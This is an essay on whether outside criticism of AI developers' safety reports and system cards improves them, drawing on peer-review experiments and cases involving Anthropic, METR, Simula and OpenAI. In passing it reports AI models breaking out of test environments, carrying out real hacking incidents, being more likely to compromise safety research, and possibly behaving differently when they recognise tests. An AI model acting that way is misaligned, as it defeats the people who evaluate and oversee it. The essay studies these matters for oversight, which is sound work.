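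Only 8.1 per cent of the reviewers in the pilot agreed to reveal their names, and these reviewers were much more positive about the papers than the rest. They decided after writing their reviews, so the difference is probably because people are more willing to sign praise. Bravo and colleagues used software to score how positive and how subjective the language of the reports was, and found little change. They did not rate the quality of the reports, and the scores don't measure whether an objection is right.

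Naming reviewers also makes them kinder. In the psychiatry trial, raters scored the tone of signed reports at 4.51 out of 5, against 4.27 for unsigned ones, so both groups were mostly polite. The effect on verdicts may be larger. Bruce and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.56 for named reviewers recommending rejection, so if half of all anonymous reviewers would reject a paper, about 36 per cent of named reviewers would. The trials' results on this varied a lot, and none can show which group judged the papers correctly. Some anonymous reviewers may reject papers too casually, or some named ones may be afraid of making enemies.

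### Counting the mistakes that reviewers miss

The quality scale measures what a review covers and how well the reviewer supports it, but not whether the reviewer is right. The 1999 trial's report acknowledges this serious weakness. A confident, courteous and well-organised review can score highly even if every objection in it is mistaken.

Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues avoided this problem by inserting eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sending it to 420 reviewers, as Smith (1997) recounts in *Peer review*. They asked some reviewers to sign their reviews and others to remain anonymous, and hid the authors' names from some of each. A further group did not know that an experiment was under way. The researchers then counted how many errors each reviewer reported.

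This is the cleanest measure of criticism because the researchers know the paper's faults, so they can count what reviewers missed as well as what they found. They couldn't do this with an ordinary document, whose faults nobody has listed. All the reviewers also read the same paper, so a difference between groups can't come from one group getting an easier paper.

The 221 reviewers who responded found few of the errors. Half found two or fewer, including the 16 per cent who found none, and nobody found more than five. Signing made no difference, with the groups' averages ranging only from 1.7 to 2.1 errors. The *BMJ* later repeated the exercise with 607 reviewers and three altered papers, each with nine major errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found between 2.6 and about 3 of them on average.

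These figures bear on the main argument for publishing safety reasoning, which is that many readers will catch what a few miss. Finding two errors in eight is a success rate of one in four. If each reviewer had an independent one-in-four chance of spotting each error:

- three reviewers would together find 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent
- ten reviewers would find 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent

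The second figure is probably too optimistic because some errors are much harder to spot than others. Suppose half the reviewers can spot each of four errors and nobody can spot the other four. The average reviewer still finds two, but a thousand reviewers together would find only four. More readers help most when they know different things, since ten doctors may all miss the same statistical mistake.

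Planted errors are also an imperfect measure of criticism. A reviewer gets no credit for noticing a real fault that the researchers did not plant, and one who decides early that a paper is hopeless may stop listing its problems. The method also doesn't test whether readers would discover a fact the text leaves out, such as that Anthropic's biological filters were inactive.

### When anyone can comment

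In 2015 the *British Journal of Surgery* tried open comment and ordinary review on the same papers. The journal posted 110 submitted papers online for three weeks each and sent about 7,000 reviewers an invitation every fortnight (Almquist, von Allmen and colleagues, 2017, *A prospective study on an innovative online forum for peer reviewing of surgical science*). Only 59 people responded, although 595 of the journal's reviewers had said in a survey a few months earlier that they would comment on papers online. The 59 respondents wrote 100 reviews of 44 papers, and one person wrote 15 of those reviews. The other 66 papers received none.

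The same 44 papers also received 115 reports from reviewers the editors had chosen. On a version of the usual scale, the volunteers' reviews scored 2.13 and the assigned reviewers' 2.84, so the volunteers did worse by much more than 0.4. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because the two raters often disagreed, with one putting it at about 1.0 and the other at about 0.4. But the editors who handled the papers also preferred the assigned reviews. Volunteers had to give their names, which may have kept some people away, and a mass email makes nobody feel personally responsible.

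Most other attempts to attract comments have gone no better. *No comment* (Wakeling, Willett and colleagues, 2018) studied journals published by PLOS and also reported the results of a trial at *Nature*. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) examined papers posted on those two websites before any journal reviewed them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *stop commenting already* (2017) gives figures for PubMed Commons, a comment service attached to a large index of medical research.

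| Where people could comment | Papers | Share with at least one comment |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* trial, 2006 | 71 | 54% |
| *British Journal of Surgery* trial, 2015 | 110 | 40% |
| bioRxiv and medRxiv, papers from 2020 | 52,736 | 7.3% |
| PLOS journals, 2003 to 2016 | 206,996 | 5.2%, leaving out the publisher's own comments |
| PubMed Commons, by 2017 | 27 million | 0.02% |

The PubMed figure is a slightly unfair measure of how often readers comment, because most of those 27 million papers were years old when the service opened in 2013. But rates were also low elsewhere for new papers with a comment box on the same page.

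Comments can still be good when they come. Carneiro and colleagues classified 1,125 comments by outsiders on the content of preprints. About 62 per cent included a criticism, correction or suggestion. Of those 694 comments, only one was a general complaint that named no particular aspect of the work, so most of the critical comments were specific, which is the first test of a good criticism. Only two comments insulted the authors.

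But only 98 comments, or 8.7 per cent, explicitly questioned one of the preprint's conclusions, and 12 provided new data. Since most preprints received no comments, fewer than one in a hundred had a conclusion questioned on the website. People may also have raised objections by email or on social media, which the researchers did not count.

Other counts give a lower share of criticism, partly because their definitions of criticism differ. Malički, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019*, looked at preprints with exactly one comment. Among outsiders' comments, 42 per cent contained praise, 29 per cent suggestions and 17 per cent criticism, and a further 12 per cent were full reviews. At PLOS, Wakeling and colleagues classed only 6.2 per cent of comments as direct criticism, but they put many remarks about faulty methods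 under "discussion", a category that made up about half of all comments. They estimated that 3.5 per cent of PLOS articles had received any comment about the research itself. Most other comments were about matters such as typing errors and press coverage.

Readers comment much more on papers that already have their attention. On preprints about COVID-19, 10.8 per cent of comments questioned a conclusion, compared with 4.3 per cent on preprints about other subjects. The PLOS article with the most comments, 206, was a study of how the hand grasps objects. It attracted little notice until nine weeks after publication, when readers spotted a reference to "the Creator". The journal later retracted it.

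Organised groups write the fullest comments. Carneiro and colleagues found 75 comments from journal clubs, university classes and similar projects, most of them written by a single group of immunologists. The 75 comments had a median length of 426 words, compared with 43 for all comments, and all but one contained a criticism, correction or suggestion.

### What carries over to AI developers

Journal reviewers have two advantages over the readers of a system card. An editor has asked each of them to review a particular paper and is waiting for the answer. The editor can also reject the paper, so the authors have to take objections seriously. Nobody assigns a system card to its readers, and they can't stop the release, which has usually happened by the time they start reading.

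The surgery experiment suggests that assigning reviewers matters a great deal, because volunteers wrote fewer and worse reviews of the same papers. AI developers will therefore probably get less from publication alone than journals get from peer review. The rates of 5 to 7 per cent probably don't apply to a famous model, though, since commentators and journalists are bound to read at least part of its system card. They are more likely to apply to a minor model's card, or to the later pages of a long one.

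Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case is closer to the organised projects, because a team had committed to reviewing one document. Developers who want more reviews like this would probably do better to have a university class or research group take on a particular report than to issue a general invitation to comment.

METR is closer to an assigned reviewer, but it can't block a release either. The trials suggest that publishing its reviews under its own name won't make them much more accurate. It might also make their verdicts softer, because named reviewers in the trials were less likely to recommend rejection.

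Expertise may matter more than any form of openness. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials in which a Spanish medical journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers. The finished papers improved by 0.58 standard deviations. This is not directly comparable with the 0.14 for naming, which measured the quality of reviews rather than papers. Both trials also came from one research team and covered only 105 manuscripts. Training reviewers had no clear effect on their reports. A developer with money for one more reviewer might do best to choose someone with expertise the others lack.

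The timing of criticism also matters. Smith describes how the *Medical Journal of Australia* posted accepted papers with their reviews about two months before printing them and invited comments. Everyone involved liked the process, but few papers changed. The Cochrane Collaboration, which summarises medical research, invited comments on its plans for reviews before carrying them out, and some of the plans changed. Smith gives no numbers, and the two groups of readers may have differed in other ways. Still, authors can act on an objection to a plan much more easily than on one to finished work. An AI developer could publish its tests and pass marks before running the tests.

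Some newer forms of peer review are closer to the situation of AI developers. In 2023, the biology journal *eLife* stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review, and it now publishes the reviewers' criticisms alongside every paper it reviews. Its authors, like AI developers, can leave an objection unanswered, but readers will see that they have. In June 2025, *Nature* began publishing the reviewers' reports for all newly submitted research papers that it accepts. Large machine-learning conferences such as ICLR post submissions and anonymous reviews on the website OpenReview, where other researchers can add comments. Because these are policy changes rather than randomised trials, a before-and-after comparison would face the same problem as the Elsevier pilot, where an existing trend looked like an effect.

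AI developers could use Godlee's method by planting errors in a private draft for outside reviewers who had agreed to the test. They should remove the errors before publication, since the public will rely on the report. The same draft could also be used to test AI models as reviewers. The share of planted errors caught would help a company judge how much a clean review should reassure it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a section contains a serious error, and a reviewer who would catch such an error one time in four finds nothing. The chance that the section contains a serious error falls only to (0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8), or about 16 per cent.

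## How expecting outside readers changes what developers write and disclose

Expecting a review may improve a document even if the reviewers find nothing wrong, because authors who know that someone will check their work may look harder for their own mistakes. They may also defend a conclusion they have already reached, or leave out whatever they think readers will attack. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's views to others "accountability", and they study these reactions to it.

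### When an audience makes people self-critical

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, produced both reactions in one experiment. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some groups confidentiality and told the others to expect a recorded conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half the groups wrote down their private thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half marked the scale first.

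Coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of the death penalty debate got a 1. Someone who worried about both horrible crimes and innocent prisoners got a 3, and someone who also worked out how to weigh the two could get a 5.

| Expected audience | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a position |
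|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting an audience whose views were unknown raised the score by about half a point among people who had not yet taken a position, and lowered it by a quarter of a point among those who had. Taking a position made no real difference to people who expected no audience, so people became defensive only when they had taken a position and also expected an audience.

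People who knew their partner's views and had time to think first tended to shift their own opinions towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average opinion was 4.8 with no audience, about 5.5 for a liberal partner and 4.4 for a conservative one.

These were quick opinions about politics, and complex thinking isn't necessarily correct. Even the most self-critical group averaged only about 2, well short of the score for seeing two sides. But later research supports the general pattern. In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. People need to learn about the audience before they make up their minds, and must not know what it wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, asks how they reached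 their conclusion and has a legitimate reason for asking. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people should respect the audience.

A system card meets few of these conditions. A developer often finishes writing one just before or after deciding to release the model, so its staff are in the position of the people who marked the scale first. They also know roughly what their readers want. Customers want high scores, investors want a smooth launch, and the best-known safety critics have published their views at length. An outside reviewer who sees an early draft is closer to the ideal audience. Bowman and colleagues substantially changed their account of the threats in Anthropic's pilot risk report while METR and an internal team were reviewing it.

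Accountability may improve reasoning less in a company than in a laboratory. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most experimenters who asked people to justify their reasoning never told them what would count as good reasoning, so participants had to find an approach that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually know which procedures their organisation approves of, and can follow them without thinking, even if the procedures are bad. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) studied advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that accountable managers sometimes emphasised the information most acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

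Readers expect a system card to contain the usual benchmarks, a comparison with the previous model and a statement that the risk is acceptable. An AI developer can supply all of this without asking whether the usual tests are still the right ones. Expecting critics may also make the document longer without making it better. According to *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), one harmful effect of accountability is that people can become more easily distracted by evidence of little value.

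Patil and colleagues think the tone of a request also matters. They expect people to respond better to "help us to understand why you see things as you do", which sounds like a curious colleague, than to "defend your views", which sounds like a prosecutor. Researchers don't yet fully understand these effects. If Patil and colleagues are right, a developer may write its next document more defensively after a critic opens with the word "reckless" than after one asks the same question politely.

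### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence from a real institution comes from the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Since the 1970s its staff had taped meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the committee, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, each after five years.

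Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned Congress that publishing transcripts of the Fed's policy meetings would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He thought members would stop trying out half-formed ideas, which economists call the conformity effect. Supporters of publication expected members to prepare more carefully, which economists call the discipline effect.

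Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both in the transcripts of 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006. They counted how often members spoke and used software that groups words into topics to estimate what each statement was about. After 1993, discussion became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers.

The economy also changed after 1993, which could explain some of this. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that people with a reputation still to make care more about what outsiders think. For each measure, they calculated:

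(change among newer members) − (change among experienced members)

Anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

They applied this to two parts of the meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. The newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics in this part, which is consistent with the discipline effect. In the second, the chairman states his preferred policy and the others respond with less preparation. The newer members spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity.

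Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring whether topics one member raised later turned up in other members' remarks. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

That conclusion is the least certain part of the study. The evidence that both effects exist is much stronger than the evidence about which is larger. A newcomer could score as influential by bringing new information, but also by guessing what Greenspan was about to discuss. Influence over topics is also weak evidence of whether interest rates were set correctly. And because the method subtracts changes common to all members, it would miss any harm that publication did equally to new and experienced ones.

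A system card resembles the first part of the meeting. Developers can prepare what they write, and they have a reason to because readers might check their numbers. The arguments inside the company about how to rate a risk are more like the second part. Outsiders had no access to those arguments until recently, but METR now has staff inside Anthropic, and a Claude model read internal messages for its review of the August risk report.

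A junior engineer who thinks the official rating is too low may hesitate to say so in a channel outsiders can read, or may be more willing to, because an outsider might take the point seriously when a manager would not. Nobody seems to have measured either effect at an AI company, but the Federal Reserve study gives some reason to worry that engineers will hold back. Developers can reduce that risk by publishing their reasons, including the best arguments on the losing side, without identifying the employees who made them.

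### The incident that Anthropic missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which described three hacking incidents the company had found by searching old test records. Rep. Casar's office asked whether those three were the only ones.

In August, while collecting records to share with METR for its upcoming investigation, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed both the break-in and the wider search on 9 September.

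Anthropic found the mistake itself because it had to give METR a complete set of records, which is harder to assemble than a summary. This is good evidence only for the benefit of outside readers who ask for the underlying records. If Anthropic had been preparing just another blog post, it would have had less reason to recheck those records, though it might still have found the fourth case later another way.

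Expecting a public audience may have contributed to the mistake. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed was a reasonable priority, since the affected organisations needed to know, but it meant Anthropic published an incomplete count.

Anthropic also withdrew the more reassuring part of its July account, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the targets were real, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

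Anthropic replaced its public position with a more embarrassing one within six weeks, the opposite of what the 1989 experiment would suggest. It might have done so anyway after studying the evidence for longer. But it had also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and staff, so it knew that a well-informed outsider would soon be checking the July explanation.

### What Simula found in a system card

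A 2026 analysis by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, led by Michael Riegler, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's public system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods. Others needed a very large computing budget, or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers.

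When Simula published its findings, outsiders could not have rerun even the simplest test, because Anthropic had switched off the models for everyone. It did so in response to a US government order to keep them from foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

More seriously, the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning it worked against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in the text they process, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but according to Simula it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

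How alarming the sevenfold increase is depends on the starting rate. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000 would be a warning, while a rise from 1 in 20 to 7 in 20 would be a reason to keep the model out of safety research. Either would belong in a summary of the model's safety, because a busy reader may read only that.

Simula could compare documents but not observe motives. Anthropic may have placed the bad results low because it expected customers and journalists to read the top. Its staff may also have thought the good results mattered more. To conceal the decline, the company could have tried to leave out the institute's finding, although the institute might then have published it independently. The worst effect of expecting an audience would be leaving facts out, and Simula could criticise the card's emphasis only because Anthropic had included the facts.

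Simula found two places where Anthropic disclosed less. The company had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training and so gets a misleadingly high score. It had also added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly notifying the user. This also makes checking harder, because an outsider who sees a low score can't easily tell whether the model is weak or the safeguard lowered the score.

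Simula found similar problems with reproducing results in OpenAI's and Google's system cards, and comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Although Anthropic had become less open about contamination, Simula judged that it still revealed more than either company about that and about how its models compared with competitors'. A fair verdict on Anthropic therefore depends on comparing its disclosures with both its own earlier ones and its rivals'.

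### The penalty for being open

Most of Simula's objections were based on information that Anthropic had chosen to publish. If a company published nothing about a model, a critic could write little about it. A developer that notices this may decide that publishing less is safer.

The incentive is easy to write down. Let B be what a developer gains from publishing, such as customers' trust or better recruits. Let P be the cost of the criticism it gets for a flawed document, and S the cost of the criticism it gets for silence. The developer does better by publishing when:

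B − P > −S, or equivalently B > P − S

If critics punish developers much more for publishing a flawed document than for publishing nothing, only developers with a lot to gain will publish detailed safety reasoning. Others will write a shorter, vaguer document, which keeps both penalties fairly low.

It isn't clear that publishing usually hurts a developer more than staying silent. xAI got some of its harshest criticism for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, and 60 British parliamentarians complained about Google's delay in publishing safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic kept publishing detailed results even after newspapers made its blackmail test famous. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful company and probably gains more from openness than its rivals do. Bad coverage is most likely to deter developers that were never keen to publish, and nobody can count the documents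 they decided not to write.

The main argument for treating a poor system card as better than none is that it gives readers something to check and commits the company to statements it may later have to correct. Critics who attack companies more fiercely for publishing a poor card than for publishing none will do the most harm to the most open companies. They may also leave everyone knowing less about the models closest to being dangerous.

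Critics could reduce P by being gentler with weak documents, but good criticism would be lost. It would be better to raise S by pressing silent rivals on the same point. For example, a critic can call the missing biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms a serious failure, then ask OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI whether their own filters cover contractors. Any company that does not answer then looks worse than it did before, and Anthropic is no longer the only one harmed by its disclosure.

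One company's disclosure can bring out information about another, as happened in July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then looked for similar incidents of its own, and on 30 July it published what it found and encouraged other developers to do the same. No critic had to arrange this, but one could ask the remaining developers whether they have searched their records and what they found.

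One objection is that this approach excuses weak work. If any card is better than none, a company can publish ten pages of favourable scores and ask for credit. "Our rivals disclose even less" is a poor defence of a safety argument, because a model's risk does not fall when a competitor discloses less. A misleading card can also do more harm than silence, because people who believe its claim that the risk is low, including the company's own employees, may be less cautious than people who know they have no information.

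The objection is right about misleading documents but not about incomplete ones. Developers who admit in a card that they were rushed, a test was weak or a result got worse should get more credit than developers who claim certainty, even if the second card looks more polished. Critics can do this without lowering their standards, because they can credit a developer for publishing a fact and still conclude that the fact counts against releasing the model. Simula did roughly this when it criticised Anthropic's presentation but also noted where OpenAI and Google disclosed less.

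The remedy also works better for facts than for reasoning. A rival can say briefly whether its filters were on, without writing a risk report. Explaining why it thinks its model would not sabotage its research would take such a report, but the rival could respond with a few confident paragraphs instead.

### What the law requires

Laws can deter developers from withholding information more reliably than critics can. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to bring it closer to California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

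| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers must publish | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators | A safety framework, broadly on California's model | Summaries of their framework and of each model report, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
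| What goes to the government | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of the risk from models used inside the company | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and a full report on each model |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None under the code itself, but the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

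SB 53 makes it illegal to release a model it covers without publishing any safety information. A large developer that did this, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025, would now risk a fine. A developer also can't avoid this requirement by announcing that its model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI said of GPT-4.1, because the law defines the term by the amount of computation used in training. Under that definition, however, a developer that trained a very capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would not have to publish a report on it.

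The European code has a different gap, because companies can decline to sign it. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The AI Act still applies to both, but they can choose other ways to show they comply.

None of the three requires a developer to publish the kind of detailed argument that drew the best criticism in earlier cases. California asks for summaries, so a company could comply with a page stating which dangers it assessed, that it found the risk acceptable and that an outside firm took part. Barrett and colleagues could not have found 20 defeaters in such a page. The European code goes much further, requiring developers to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, how much margin for error they have allowed and what would make their justification fail. But this explanation goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only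 a summary.

California's law gives developers some reasons to be vague. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor could challenge each extra claim. An exemption for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds reduces this risk. The law also allows fines for companies that break their own frameworks. This gives the frameworks some force, but a company's lawyers will prefer "we will consider further testing" to "we will run these six tests".

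Tetlock and Mellers describe how, when organisations answer only for following a proper process, the process can become a ritual meant mainly to deflect awkward questions. They were writing about intelligence agencies, whose official standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. An AI developer could meet the same standards on paper while learning very little about its model.

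SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so we can't yet know how many companies will do only the minimum. Anthropic's August report goes far beyond what California requires, but Anthropic published long system cards before the law existed, so the report is weak evidence of how the law affects a reluctant company. The fairest test would be whether companies that used to publish late or not at all now publish documents in which outsiders can find specific mistakes.

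To keep disclosure from becoming a formality, lawmakers could make developers answer for results as well as process. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) tested these forms of accountability on more than a thousand forecasters over ten months. Those who had to answer for both their reasoning and their accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge more effectively than those who answered only for accuracy.

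A developer could publish a few predictions with each risk report and score them in the next one. Anthropic, for example, might estimate how many serious incidents it will find in the next six months, or how a future model will do on a particular test. METR has complained that the company makes few predictions that a test could prove wrong. A developer whose last three forecasts had failed would find it harder to rely on a confident argument.

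A developer could also learn to make easy forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers write that the food company H. J. Heinz once paid its division managers bonuses only if their earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance, which cost the company money. A developer that chose its own predictions would have similar opportunities, so someone else should choose at least some of them.

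## Whether criticism changes developers' documents and decisions

A developer that accepts a criticism can correct its wording, gather better evidence, change a risk estimate or policy, or change its decision to release a model. An employee can correct a sentence in minutes, while delaying a launch can cost the company a great deal of money. Developers have published good examples of corrected wording and better evidence, and one example of changed training, which Anthropic credits partly to reviewers. Criticism of a safety document doesn't appear to have changed a release decision in any documented case.

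### What Anthropic rewrote in a week

The best-documented corrections came from METR's review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March. METR then reviewed the revised version and published both reviews. In the second, it dropped two issues it had graded significant and six it had graded minor. The cause of the revisions is unusually clear because METR states that Anthropic made them in response to its draft and questions.

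One significant issue was where a model might acquire bad aims. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR replied that bad aims could also come from earlier stages, when the model learns to predict text and to imitate example answers. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly explained which abilities a model would need for sabotage, and METR wanted claims that a test could prove wrong.

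Six significant issues remained. Five concerned weak evidence, which Anthropic could not have fixed in a week of editing. For example, METR wanted Anthropic to train a model to hide its reasoning and then measure how well the model did so. Anthropic could have fixed the sixth by adding a sentence. METR thought the report should say that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2025 pilot report had included this condition, but the newer report omitted it and Anthropic's revision did not restore it.

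These revisions first appeared in a private draft. METR wrote in its summary of the two reviews that it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. METR made a similar assumption in May about the miscounted answer in the staff survey.

Readers without private access have also prompted corrections. The clearest case is from April 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the two unclear passages in its policy and credited readers for the changes.

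Another correction that month has no known cause. On 7 April, in a risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would need to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had an achievable path to doing so. Three days later, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement", and only for the alignment failures it had already identified in that model. This is much weaker, because fixing known failures may not be enough to keep the risk low. The new version's change log does not appear to credit a critic. An outsider may have complained, or an employee may have decided that the original claim was too strong.

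### What METR asked for and what Anthropic did next

The pilot report of October 2025 led to the most important change that Anthropic has linked to reviewers. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they had learned a great deal from drafting the report and from working with METR and an internal review team. They said this had supported changes to Anthropic's training methods that were intended to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Such a change is more valuable than a revision to a report because it affects the models themselves. But METR shares the credit with Anthropic's own staff, and "supported" could mean that the company already wanted to make the change.

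Bowman and colleagues also replied to their critics in writing. They largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they listed some possible improvements in an appendix. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for it.

METR made more requests in 2026, and the results were mixed.

| What METR wanted | When it published the request | What Anthropic did |
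|---|---|---|
| Investigate whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them | March | Listed the problem among the limitations of its August argument |
| Monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10 per cent | March | By August, monitored between 0.02 and 100 per cent of internal traffic, depending on its type |
| Have someone attack its monitoring system to find weaknesses | March | Let a METR employee do so for three weeks |
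| Give staff a survey answer below 1 per cent, ask more people and use neutral wording | May | No confirmed change |
| Report earlier signs that AI is speeding up research | May | Estimated the speedup in August |
| Give up its general right to veto METR's reviews | March and May | Gave it up for evaluators under the terms it announced in October |

The request about models recognising tests was probably the most important, because it addressed METR's main disagreement in March. Anthropic's August report included a section titled "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Anthropic thereby acknowledged a weakness in the argument, but METR had asked for an investigation, and acknowledging the weakness doesn't show how much it matters.

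The survey is harder to judge. In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported another internal survey and printed examples of the model falling short of the company's researchers. METR had by then sent its list of disagreements but not its finished review, so any response by Anthropic could only have been to the list. The new examples gave the public a kind of evidence that METR had found useful when it saw private examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes.

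Anthropic also started to rely on a different question, whether the pace of AI progress had doubled. This was its early warning threshold by August, and a survey about entry-level jobs does not measure it. This fits METR's complaint that research could speed up dangerously before AI fully automated it, but the complaint probably didn't cause the change. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of its research when METR reviewed the February report. By April, before METR published its objection, the policy also contained a threshold based on doubling.

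Anthropic changed its rules for reviewers. Its August report listed redaction and external review among the parts of its policy that had changed since February. It kept the right to veto reviews for longer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could still have blocked the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although the reviewers made minor edits after hearing its comments. METR had written in March that it wanted the company's control limited to redactions. By the review of 5 November, METR described only a right to remove nonpublic information.

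METR presumably pressed for this change in private, since it had twice stated the aim in public. But when Anthropic announced the new arrangements in October, it linked them to a commitment it had made the month before and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. Anthropic did not mention METR's request.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, according to Axios. It did not say that a critic had found a mistake in the February report.

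METR's published reviews cannot have persuaded Anthropic to raise the rating, because METR agreed with the lower rating in March and published its review of the August misalignment section two months after the rating changed. METR's criticisms may have made Anthropic less confident, but there is no evidence that they did.

The UK AI Security Institute has a better claim to some of the credit, because some of the worrying incidents occurred in its tests. But it contributed new facts about how the models behaved, so its influence is evidence for letting outsiders test models, which a company could do without publishing its reasoning.

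Anthropic had also become more worried before August. In its April update on Mythos Preview, it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Someone who compared only the February and August reports would miss the April update and could easily credit the change to any criticism that appeared over the summer.

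Anthropic also revised its February assessment of chemical and biological risk upwards because it had itself discovered the gap in its filters, according to The Next Web.

### What OpenAI did with 22 recommendations

OpenAI has published the clearest record of a developer's response to reviewers. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. People can retrain the models for harmful purposes, and OpenAI cannot take back the copies. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible.

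Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described this method, which they called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. OpenAI then compared the results with the threshold for "High" capability in its safety framework, the level it was trying to rule out.

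OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. They read an early draft of the paper, received some nonpublic details and had a one-hour Q&A with its authors. OpenAI reported in the gpt-oss model card that it had acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent.

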